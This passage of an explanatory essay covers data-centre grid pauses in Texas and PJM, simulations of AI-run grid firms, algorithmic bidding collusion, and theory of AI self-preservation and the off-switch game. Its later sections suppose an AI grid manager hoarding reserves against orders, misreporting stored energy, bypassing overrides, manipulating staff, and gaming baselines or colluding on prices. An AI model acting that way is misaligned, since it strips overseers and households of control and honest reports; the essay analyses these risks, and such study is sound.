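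In September Abbott also had the state's environmental agency stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed in mid-November, but by 28 November the National Law Review had found no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals. Some news reports took the agency's move to mean that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December, and the regulator plans to discuss them a week later.

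The pause affects how many more data centres will compete for power in later years, but it doesn't help households in a shortage this winter, because data centres that are already running keep their connections. It also shows that a government can suspend new grid connections for a whole class of customers for months, even where there is a duty to serve them. Some developers will try to avoid the grid as a result. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advises developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting up that don't depend on ERCOT's process. A data centre with its own gas turbines doesn't compete with homes for capacity on the power lines, but it may still compete with power stations for gas.

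### Why PJM could not do the same

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, across 13 states and Washington, D.C., and buys commitments from power stations years in advance. National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, fell 6,831 MW short of what it needed for 2028/29. Demand from data centres was the main cause.

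PJM proposed that new large users should bring new generating capacity with them. Those that didn't could still connect if they agreed to reduce their demand in the run-up to a grid emergency. On 9 October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, rejected this plan on the grounds that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared to discriminate against large users (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

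The discrimination objection rests on the same principle as the duty to serve, and here that principle protected data centres. The state authority objection is about who decides. FERC objected in its order, quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, that parts of the plan would dictate which retail customers lose power. FERC did let PJM set up a register of sites that use 50 MW or more, so PJM can now find out where the data centres are but can't cut their power first.

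Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that, as a result, PJM can't single out new data centres to lose power before homes, hospitals or schools in an emergency. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks that data centres without critical functions should lose power first once voluntary reductions have run out, but that state regulators must make that rule. Texas avoided this problem because ERCOT's grid lies within one state and is largely outside FERC's authority. The Texas legislature could settle the matter in one law, while more than a dozen governments would need to agree in PJM's region.

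PJM tried another approach after FERC ordered six regional grid operators in June to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes PJM's response, which includes new kinds of transmission service that let a data centre connect sooner if it agrees to cut its demand when ordered. The data centre would have to show that it can do so within five minutes. PJM would suspend the service for 120 days if the data centre ignored one order and end the service if it ignored another.

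This may fare better than the October plan, since FERC has clear authority over transmission service and the customer chooses whether to take it. PJM has asked for several of the changes to take effect on 16 March 2027. Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in part of the central United States, proposes stricter terms for users who want to connect where there is spare capacity. They would have to stop drawing power altogether whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour.

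When PJM's grid came under strain in mid-October, the federal government looked for more supply instead of deciding which customers had priority. T&D World reports that an Energy Department order let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort before declaring the highest level of emergency. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

### How much can a data centre give up?

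Companies that build data centres can argue that nobody needs to choose between them and households, because they can pay for the grid they use, supply their own power and pause some computing when electricity is short.

Making large customers pay for network improvements protects household bills better than it protects household supply. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes guidelines under which a large customer pays for any improvement that would not have been needed without that customer, even if others benefit too. Howland's *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (2026) reports that several utilities in PJM's region have signed a voluntary pledge with a similar aim.

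But it is difficult to work out who caused a cost. FERC suspended PJM's emergency purchase of new capacity in September, partly because PJM's method of sharing the cost might have missed new data centres that were already in its baseline forecast. Even a data centre that has paid all its bills leaves less power for other customers during a shortage. Pennsylvania's guidelines also make large customers pay minimum charges when they choose to cut their demand, which gives them less reason to do so.

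Data centres' own generation is a better answer, if it is new. If a data centre makes a deal with a power station that already supplies the grid, everyone else loses that supply. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires any capacity such a station could previously provide on demand to remain available when ERCOT expects an emergency. PJM wants to cap the on-site generation a customer can count against its grid use at 50 MW, with some exemptions.

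**Flexible computing** is attractive because it needs no new power station. AI training can often pause for an hour without much harm, but someone who has asked a chatbot a question won't wait that long. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues tested flexible computing at a commercial data centre in Phoenix, Arizona (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025). Their software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs on a cluster of 256 AI chips. This cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours during peak grid demand and kept performance within the limits set for each kind of job.

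This was measured on real equipment, but the cluster would have drawn well under 1 MW, and the Texas law applies only to sites of 75 MW or more. Several of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. A full-size data centre might do better or worse, depending on how much of its work can wait.

A 25 percent cut may also be too small. In the worked example with a 20 MW shortage, the data centre used 50 MW, so a 25 percent cut would free 12.5 MW and homes would still lose 7.5 MW. Sparing the homes would take a 40 percent cut. Winter emergencies can also last for days, and a training job that can wait three hours may not be able to wait that long. In deep or long shortages, the data centre would have to run its backup generators or shut down much of its computing, and the Texas rules rely on those options.

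### When software decides

In Phoenix, software chose which jobs to slow down, within limits that people had set. This is likely to become normal if grid operators require fast cuts, because nobody can review thousands of jobs in the five minutes that PJM would allow. An AI manager making these choices works for the data centre's owner. Its objective would probably be to lose as little valuable computing as possible, so its response to an order would depend on the penalty for disobeying.

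PJM's proposed 120-day suspension is 960 times as long as a three-hour cut. If every hour without service costs the owner the same, software that counted only money would ignore the order only if it had about a 99.9 percent chance of getting away with it. A meter on the connection leaves almost no chance of that, so the software would obey. But the suspension is still a penalty, though a very large one, and the software might accept it if the data centre had enough generators to keep running throughout, or if one job near its deadline was worth far more than usual.

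A switch that the utility controls comes closer to a hard constraint. Texas law requires utilities to be able to cut off new data centres on the high-voltage network, so they need not rely on the owner's software to cut demand. This may become the most useful part of the law as more data centres automate their response. However, the switch is crude because it could cut off access to a hospital's patient records along with a chatbot.

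Software inside the data centre can separate critical jobs from the rest, but it relies on the owner's description of each job. An owner could label too much work critical to keep profitable jobs running, and the utility, which sees only the total demand, could not tell. If states follow Rosner's advice and spare critical computing, someone independent will have to check the labels.

Paying for reductions creates another problem, because the grid operator has to estimate how much a data centre would have used otherwise. Suppose a data centre normally uses 60 MW and the operator bases its estimate on the previous day. With 24 hours' notice, the software could raise demand to 80 MW for a day and then drop to 50. The owner would get paid for a 30 MW reduction when the grid had gained only 10, and the extra demand might have made the shortage worse. An owner could do this by hand, but a system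 that uses reinforcement learning to raise revenue might learn to do it without anyone intending it. A fixed ceiling, like the lower limit in Batch Zero, is harder to exploit, because ERCOT only has to check whether the data centre's demand is below it.

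## What happens when several AI-assisted grid companies each pursue their own payoff?

In the freezing town, one system controls the whole grid, but most real grids have many companies that generate or sell electricity. Each could use an AI manager to increase its own profit. Even if every system does what its owner wants, together they can produce a result that none of the owners would have chosen.

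### Potential games and the price of anarchy

Suppose a generator supplies a load aggregator, a company that manages electricity demand for many customers. Each chooses either 10 or 20 MW for the next hour. Each megawatt costs the generator $20 to produce and is worth $50 to the aggregator. If their choices don't match, both pay a penalty of $100 for every megawatt of difference. For simplicity, no money passes between them. The table shows the value of the electricity minus the production cost and the penalty, which is counted once.

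| | Aggregator takes 10 MW | Aggregator takes 20 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Generator produces 10 MW | $300 | −$200 |
| Generator produces 20 MW | −$900 | $600 |

If both start at 10 MW, neither will move alone. The aggregator would gain $500 worth of electricity by taking 20 MW but would pay a $1,000 penalty. The generator would spend another $200 and pay the same penalty. So they stay at $300, although they could reach $600 by moving together. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

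The example is also a *potential game*, which means that when one player changes its choice, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the number in the table. If the aggregator alone moved to 20 MW, it would lose $500, and the number in the table would also fall by $500, from $300 to −$200. Any change that improves a player's own payoff therefore raises the shared number too. Players who take turns making such changes will eventually reach a point where none can gain by changing alone, but the number there may not be the highest in the table.

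The *price of anarchy* measures this loss by comparing the best joint outcome with the equilibrium that self-interested players reach, usually the worst one if there are several. In the example it is 600 divided by 300, or 2. *Supply Function Equilibrium in Networked Electricity Markets* (2023) defines it for power markets as the total cost of generation at equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, so a value of 1.2 would mean that electricity costs 20 percent more to produce than necessary. This loss brings no benefit in return, unlike the price of fairness, which a government accepts in order to protect someone.

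### RAND's simulation

In January 2025 RAND published *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues that uses a potential game to study how AI might affect a grid as more companies adopt it. The paper adapts a model that Shengyi Wang and colleagues published in 2020. Generators choose how much to produce and want to keep their costs down. Load aggregators choose how much demand to take on and gain by serving more. Everyone incurs a heavy penalty if production doesn't match consumption plus the losses on the power lines. The potential function measures social welfare, and its best value is close to zero, so the results are negative.

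At each step, some players lose their network connection at random, and the model picks one player to reconsider its choice. If that player is still connected, it chooses option a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

Here u(a) is the player's payoff from option a if nobody else moves, and the sum covers all the player's options. The higher T is, the more reliably the player picks the best option, but a bad choice is always possible. For example, if a player has two options and T times the difference in payoff is 5, it will pick the worse one about once in 150 tries.

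An AI-assisted player can choose any of its options. The others can choose only options close to their current one, on the assumption that people can't evaluate distant options well or prefer to avoid big changes. "AI" means very little here, since the AI-assisted players don't learn or make forecasts. They are the players from the 2020 model, and the human players are the same players with some options removed.

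Tapia and colleagues ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

| Setting | Result on the welfare scale |
|---|---|
| One AI-assisted player of each type | Slow climb to the best outcome, ending at about −15,000 on average |
| Three of each type | Faster climb, fairly stable, ending at about −16,000 on average |
| Six, ten or twelve of each type | Fast climb, but more runs then slide towards about −4.5 million as AI spreads |
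| Six generators only, or six aggregators only | Slow climb to the best outcome, less stable with generators only |

The grid seems to have had the best combination of speed and stability with three adopters of each type, although one sentence in the paper gives the number as six. Either way, it did well while AI-assisted players were a minority. A small trial could therefore be misleading, because the first few adopters would make the grid work better without revealing the problems that more adopters would cause.

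### How small mistakes become large ones

The slide begins with a rare bad choice. Suppose a generator is producing 50 MW. If it can change its output by only 5 MW at a time, its worst mistake leaves it at 45 or 55 MW, and the next player can easily make up the difference. If it can choose any output from 0 to 200 MW, it might jump to 150 and leave the grid with 100 MW too much power. Players limited to 5 MW changes would need twenty turns to correct that.

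The next player may also be the wrong type to correct the mistake, since a generator can only partly offset an aggregator's mistake, or it may make a bad choice of its own. The AI-assisted generator could go straight back, but only on its next turn. By then the others may have adjusted to the 150 MW, and going back would create a new mismatch. This is probably the same trap as in the two-player example, where nobody gains by moving alone. In RAND's copy of the original model, where every player had the full range, no run that reached the poor equilibrium returned to the best outcome.

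No player in this simulation hoards resources or disobeys anyone. The players' payoffs include a penalty for unbalancing the grid, so their interests are closer to the public's than those of many real companies. The slide comes from how the players' choices combine, so it would continue if a public body took over one of the generators and left its software unchanged.

### Limiting the range of actions

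If large jumps cause the slide, forbidding them might stop it. When Tapia and colleagues limited the AI-assisted players to options near their current one, the runs stabilized at about −970,000. That is much better than −4.5 million, but about 65 times as far from zero as the −15,000 that the grid reached with a single adopter of each type. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider limit might do better, but they didn't test one, so nobody knows whether any limit gives both stability and a good result.

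Like other hard constraints, a limit on the size of each move can prevent an adequate response in an emergency. If a 500 MW power station fails, the grid needs a large response within seconds, and a battery that may change its output only slightly can't provide it. A regulator could relax the limit during emergencies, but the AI manager would then have its widest range of options when a bad choice would do the most damage.

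RAND also proposes keeping AI away from critical points on the grid and having people oversee it. The mathematics also implies that a central authority could get players out of the poor equilibrium by moving several of them at once, just as the generator and the aggregator could go from 10 to 20 MW together. Real grids have such an authority in the grid operator, which coordinates supply and demand across many companies. The operator in the model only tells players when to reconsider, so the model probably exaggerates how hard it is to recover from a mistake.

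### How far to trust the result

The working paper has not had formal peer review, and it tests one algorithm on one model. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the findings of the 2020 paper. They found the same kind of stable equilibrium far below zero, but also a much better outcome near zero that Wang and colleagues had not reported. They suggest that different starting conditions or parameters may explain the difference. The slide from one outcome to the other could depend on the same details. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading blackouts, which might make large mistakes even more damaging.

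Three other AI advantages did not cause a slide. In separate simulations, AI-assisted players got more turns, lost their connection half as often, or picked the best option more reliably because they had a higher T. In each case the runs rose to a stable level. But the researchers changed one capability at a time, so these players apparently still had the narrow range of options.

The simulation gives an AI manager more options but doesn't reduce its mistakes, so it leaves out the most important case, since a good AI manager would presumably have more options and make fewer mistakes. If mistakes became rare enough, the slide might take so long that it hardly mattered. But companies that bought the same software might all make the same mistake at once, whereas the model's players make mistakes independently.

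The model's welfare measure adds up benefits and costs but doesn't record who receives the electricity. RAND lists equity measures among the things future work should add.

### When software sets the bids

Companies on a real grid also compete on price. In a typical wholesale market, each generator's owner sets a price for its power, and the grid operator accepts the cheapest combination of offers that the lines can carry. Owners are starting to hand this bidding to software that learns from experience. This could lead to *tacit collusion*, in which competitors keep prices high without agreeing to.

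Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, simulated four learning generators on a network with seven connection points. Each tried to maximise its own profit and saw only its own sales, its own profit and the prices across the network. The generators played 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in costs, and lines with or without limits.

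High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a generator can charge more whenever the lines can't bring in enough power from its rivals. The researchers therefore chose the three versions that looked most suspicious, all of them with line limits, and ran three tests:

- They forced one generator to go for the highest immediate profit. In both low-demand markets, rivals responded by cutting their bids, which reduced its profit, and later raised them again. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness.
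- They retrained the generators with very little memory and almost no regard for future profit. Bids did not generally fall, but the punishment disappeared.
- They let the generators take turns switching to whatever bid paid best at that moment. In the low-demand markets this was profitable at first, but most of them ended up earning less than before.

The third market, with medium demand, failed all three tests, and the researchers attribute its high prices to the structure of the network. They call the results for the low-demand markets consistent with tacit collusion, but describe them as an alarm bell rather than a conclusion. That caution seems right. The researchers picked the three markets because they looked suspicious, so the results don't show how common collusion is. Bids also stayed high among generators that could barely remember the past, which weakens the case for collusion.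 During training, the part of the software that evaluated each generator's choices could also use information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share.

In a shortage, generators may be able to raise prices without colluding. *A Structural Characterization of Market Power in Electric Power Networks* (2017) proves that the price of anarchy stays low as long as the remaining producers could easily cover demand if any one withdrew, whatever their market shares. Suppose demand is 100 MW and three companies have 100 MW of capacity each. If one shut down, the other two could easily cover demand. But if ten companies have 10.5 MW each, the grid needs all ten, so each can demand a high price despite its small market share. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulations with transmission line limits, prices rose furthest above the competitive level when demand was high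 and the generators had similar costs.

### Rivals that share the same software

Collusion could also come from a shared supplier. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines the real bids of 52 large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market between April 2025 and February 2026. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of the capacity whose bidding software Eschenbaum could identify.

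Batteries that run the same software would bid alike even if the software served each owner separately, because they share forecasts. Eschenbaum therefore took evening hours when a battery had priced some of its power just too high to sell, and recalculated the market outcome as if the battery had offered that power at a lower price. In some cases the owner would have made more money, but the market price would have fallen and other companies' batteries on the same software would have earned less. Where one software supplier ran between about 30 and 70 percent of the battery capacity priced near the market level, the bids looked as if the software gave those companies' profits about as much weight as the owner's. Below 30 percent, he found no sign of this.

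The restraint might instead come from an owner's contracts or worries about battery wear, which outsiders can't see. These hidden costs would have to be implausibly large at most levels of market share, but in one case for Fluence $8 per megawatt-hour would be enough. The result of a second check is harder to explain with hidden costs. Eschenbaum assembled 500 groups of batteries that used other software and had similar capacity, and none of them accounted for the bids as well as the batteries that shared a supplier.

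He estimates that this costs consumers about A$5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market but could grow as companies build more batteries. The finding is about prices and excludes six days when they were extreme for a sustained period, so it shows little about how the software behaves in a severe shortage. It also doesn't show that anyone at Tesla or Fluence intended this, because he inferred the software's objective from its bids.

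About 83 percent of the rival profits at stake belonged to companies other than the one holding back power. A regulator who checks only battery ownership would count those companies as independent competitors. To find the problem, the regulator would also have to ask each one whose software writes its bids.

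## Why might an AI manager keep resources or control for itself?

In RAND's simulation and in the Australian battery market, software caused harm by serving each company's own payoff. A reservoir agent that keeps water after officials have ordered its release is different, because its owner may gain nothing from the water. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a capable system could hoard like this even if nobody told it to. When they write that a system "has a reason" to do something, this need only mean that doing it raises the system's expected score.

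### The argument from instrumental goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot cannot play if it is turned off, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to acquire resources, at other people's expense if necessary, even though nobody programmed it to do either. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

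Bostrom (2012) defends two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very capable system won't necessarily arrive at humane goals by itself. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes calling such an aim a "drive" because the word suggests an urge. People file tax returns, for example, without any urge to do so, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims.

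Applied to an AI manager, the argument has five steps:

1. The system chooses actions by their expected effect on its objective.
2. Stored energy, spare generators and authority over more switches give it more options later, and it can usually leave them unused if they don't help.
3. If people switch it off or change its objective, it can no longer act on the present one.
4. Keeping resources and preventing interference therefore tend to raise its expected score, for nearly any objective.
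5. If it can foresee these effects and nothing counts against such actions, it will take them.

The fifth step excludes a lot of existing grid software. A program that solves the load-shedding problem for the next hour has no variable for its own shutdown, so it can't plan around being shut down. The argument applies only to a system that plans further ahead and models the people who supervise it. An agent based on a language model could meet that condition, since a few sentences in its instructions are enough to describe the control room.

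Bostrom's strongest claims about acquiring resources concern superintelligent systems that could easily expand into space. He accepts that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or with rivals of similar power, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. An AI that manages a grid is also limited in how much energy it can store, because a battery holds only so much and a full reservoir spills. It could more easily accumulate control, such as authority over more equipment or longer periods without review.

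### An override as a disturbance

Suppose an AI manager's objective is to keep a power grid's supply and demand in balance. A shortage has left one district dark, and the town's batteries hold 60 megawatt-hours. Officials order the operator to use that energy for the dark district. The system already counts the grid as balanced, because the customers it can't supply have been disconnected. Under that objective, emptying the batteries would gain nothing and would remove a reserve the grid might need at night, so even a 1 percent chance of needing it makes keeping the energy the better choice.

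Bostrom describes a similar effect in a system whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count would add less certainty than the one before, but the system would continue as long as it lost nothing by using the resources and no other action had a higher expected value. A goal that sounds modest therefore doesn't limit how much the system takes.

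Control engineers use the word *disturbance* for anything that pushes a controlled quantity away from its target, such as a cloud over a solar farm. The officials' order affects the balancing system in much the same way, as an outside event that worsens the expected balance. Good controllers anticipate disturbances and compensate for them. This system could compensate by giving another district less power in order to recharge the batteries or, if it were more capable, by reporting less stored energy than there is so that officials don't ask for it.

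Builders usually want a system to work around problems. Chin (2026) notes in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that an agent must persist through setbacks to be useful for long tasks, but will resist correction if it treats human intervention as one more obstacle. When a switch jammed in Shaoxing, the automation rightly carried on without it. If a dispatcher had deliberately held the switch in place, the same behaviour would have bypassed an override. A system that detects only that the switch didn't move can't tell a jam from an override.

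Rules might not stop a system that is good at working around obstacles. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his paper, Omohundro (2009) argues that an intelligent system will treat barriers to self-modification as problems to solve if the modification serves its goals. A hard constraint in conventional optimisation software is safer than this suggests, because the program only searches among plans that satisfy it. A rule given to an agent in ordinary words is closer to the barriers he describes.

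A better objective would remove part of the problem. If the AI manager were penalized for every hour a household spent without power, it would release the energy unless it expected a worse shortage later, as a careful human dispatcher would. But suppose officials heard the case for keeping the reserve and ordered its release anyway. A dispatcher would normally comply, but the order wouldn't change the AI manager's score for holding the energy, because obeying officials isn't part of that score.

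### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a system that can treat an order as evidence about its goal. The system aims to do what a person values but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait for the person to either let the plan go ahead or switch the system off. Switching off has a value of 0.

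Suppose that an AI manager plans to keep the batteries full for the evening. On a scale of what people want, the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the system waits for a dispatcher who always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

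The system gains 4 by waiting because her decision contains information that it lacks. It doesn't need to value obedience.

Real dispatchers make mistakes. If she is wrong at a rate e, for good and bad plans alike, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. The table adds a system that is 90 percent sure of its plan and one that is certain.

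| Dispatcher's error rate | Value of waiting if 60% sure (acting: 2) | Value of waiting if 90% sure (acting: 8) | Value of waiting if certain (acting: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 40% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With these payoffs, a system that thinks its plan is probably good should wait for the dispatcher only if she is wrong less often than the system expects to be. If it is 90 percent confident, her error rate must be below 10 percent. A system that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, even if the dispatcher never errs, and it loses if she sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a system that is sure what a person wants will defer only if that person is perfectly rational. A system may therefore stop deferring if it becomes too certain or if the people overseeing it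 make too many mistakes.

If a dispatcher is wrong half the time, waiting for her decision is worth half as much to an AI system as acting without her. More generally, if the system models a person's decisions as random, waiting can never be worth more than the better of acting and switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random shutdown to being struck by lightning. A grid manager that models staff interventions as disturbances therefore has no reason to leave the override working. To give it one, its builders would have to make it model the staff as people who tend to stop bad plans and allow good ones.

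For a system whose belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the person allows the plan, and E[π′] is how quickly that probability rises, on average, as the plan gets better. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the system's best guess. The first term is the benefit of informed correction, and the second is the loss the system would expect if the corrections were random. More uncertainty raises the first term, but that term stays at zero if the person's decisions don't respond to the plan's value.

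The researchers also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person allows a plan of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic person. With β at 10, the person is wrong about 27 percent of the time when the plan is worth +10 or −10, and about 48 percent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A system that was 60 percent sure that its plan was good would defer on the large decision and act alone on the small one. That would suit a grid if its staff made fewer mistakes when the stakes were high, but in an emergency they are tired and have the least time to think.

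Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think an AI should always defer to people. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the child switch it off. But an AI manager that considered the night-shift staff no more competent than a toddler would have the same reason to bypass them.

A value of zero for switching off is more realistic for a robot than for a power grid. Suppose stopping the plan means switching off the AI manager and running the grid badly by hand, at a value of −4. Waiting is then worth 4.4 − 10.8e, where e is the dispatcher's error rate, and it beats acting only while e is below about 22 percent. A good *manual fallback*, the ability to run the service safely without the AI system, therefore gives the system more reason to defer and makes it safer for people to switch the system off.

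Builders can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' model, the system is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. Extra uncertainty strengthens its reason to wait but makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the system has more actions to choose from, and a grid manager has a great many.

Too little uncertainty is probably the more serious risk. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' analysis as showing that a system has less reason to allow shutdown if it is too certain and knows the person to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the person is imperfectly rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and warns against building AI on machine-learning models that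 don't account for uncertainty. A system that learns from every shortage may become surer of its judgement each year, so its reason to defer could weaken just as it gains a good record and its owner gives it more authority.

In the original off-switch game, the system can learn what is good only from the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a system with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself. An AI manager with smart meters in every street has many such sources.

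The game includes only one person, while a shortage involves an owner, control-room staff, thousands of households and a government. Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what those are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He lists as an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person. This gap is serious on a grid because a system that is uncertain about what its owner wants has a reason to defer only to its owner. A minister's order gives it little information about the owner's wishes, unless the owner wants to obey the law, so the system may treat the order as a hazard to manage rather than a ruling to follow.

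### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes. A corrigible AI manager would therefore carry out overrides, describe their risks honestly, report a broken link between the control room and a substation, and make sure the override still worked after a software update.

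Builders could reward the system for accepting shutdown, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose the system expects 100 points if it runs until midnight. If shutdown earns 80, it gains by blocking the switch. If shutdown earns 120, it gains by getting itself switched off, perhaps by alarming the staff. At exactly 100 it is indifferent, but the value of running changes from hour to hour, so the builders would have to keep adjusting the reward. An indifferent system also has no reason to repair a broken switch.

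The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version, which Thorstad explains. Under six assumptions, an agent that can influence its shutdown button will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the consequences.

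Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, have tried to avoid the dilemma by training agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. The agents choose at random how long they will run and try to do well in that time. According to Thorstad, they learned to do this almost perfectly in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes unrelated to electricity. He objects that there are often good reasons to prefer a longer run, so this training makes agents less useful. For example, an AI manager should protect the control system's power supply in a storm while still letting staff shut the system down, but an agent with no preference about how long it ran might not protect the supply.

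A system that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid situations where staff intervene if overrides lower its score during training. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning methods can prevent this, in a result described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. These methods can still learn the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided the interruptions stay within certain limits. But they don't give a system that can plan around people a reason to accept overrides.

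Even a system that cares about the public could fail the condition against manipulation. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a goal of human welfare rules out destroying the people it is meant to serve, but still gives the system a reason to make sure that nobody uses the override. A system running a power grid could do this by always presenting its own plan as favorably as possible, so that staff never refused it. The staff would then have lost control, even if every household had heat. Clark limits this argument to systems that treat their goal as settled and see no value in being corrected, and accepts that a system with real uncertainty about its goal may prefer to defer.

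### Would a random goal lead to hoarding?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices those desires are likely to favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's present desires and keeping more choices open, but none towards the other aims on Bostrom's list. He concludes that these three biases support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. Clark quotes him as giving no better than even odds that the agent will promote its own survival.

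If nobody knows anything about the agent's desires, it should be considered as likely to prefer staying on as switching off. Any set of desires that makes staying on better has an equally likely mirror image that makes switching off better.

Two of Gallow's biases still favour holding water in a reservoir. Suppose the agent can release the water at noon, at six or at midnight, or keep it. If each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, holding the water at noon is the right choice three times out of four, because it leaves the other three outcomes open. The agent also leaves more to chance if an official can order a release at any moment. This is only a bias, since one random agent in four would release the water at noon.

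The best reply to Gallow is that builders would choose an AI manager's objective rather than pick it at random, and nearly every plausible choice requires somebody or something to keep running the service. Clark makes a similar but more general point. If a goal requires the system to keep operating for some time, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the distribution of possible goals. He concedes that this establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what a system will do.

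For a grid, though, the reply proves less about self-preservation than it seems to. Stable electricity needs a competent controller, but not necessarily this one. If the staff replace the system with an equally good one that has the same objective, the grid stays just as stable. Bostrom notes that software agents may have little reason to preserve a particular copy of themselves, and that keeping the same final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. The system would therefore have the strongest incentive to resist a replacement or override that changes its priorities, as a public mandate in a shortage does.

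Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require a system to protect its goals. If they are right, an AI manager could accept a new objective without making a mistake in reasoning. But a planner that scores the whole future by its present formula will still give a low score to a future run on a different formula, whether or not that is rational. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, says that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. That question matters less on a grid, where engineers can calculate how much a full reservoir reduces the chance of a blackout.

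### What else does the system value?

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent may have many goals. Staying switched on might help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Nobody can conclude that the agent will resist shutdown without knowing its goals, how much weight it gives each and how it settles conflicts between them.

In the grid case, suppose the AI manager gives 3 points to keeping the reserve, which serves its stability goal, and 5 points to obeying an official order, which serves another goal. It releases the energy when ordered to, even though the reserve would still help stability. Thorstad is right that the usefulness of a resource doesn't settle what the system will do. But if a storm raises the value of the reserve to 30 points, the system keeps it. A fixed weight on obedience fails in a severe shortage, just as the $4,000 penalty failed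 to protect homes when the data centre's work became more valuable. With a strict priority for valid orders, the system would obey them however valuable the reserve became, but someone would have to define a valid order.

Thorstad also argues that a request can change what an agent believes. If people ask an agent to shut down, it should think it more likely that continuing would do harm. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it depends on the same conditions. An AI manager could infer from an order to release water that a hospital has run out of generator fuel, but only if it regards officials as informed about such things. Thorstad expects agents to be more likely to honour urgent requests with good reasons behind them, which suggests that officials should explain their orders.

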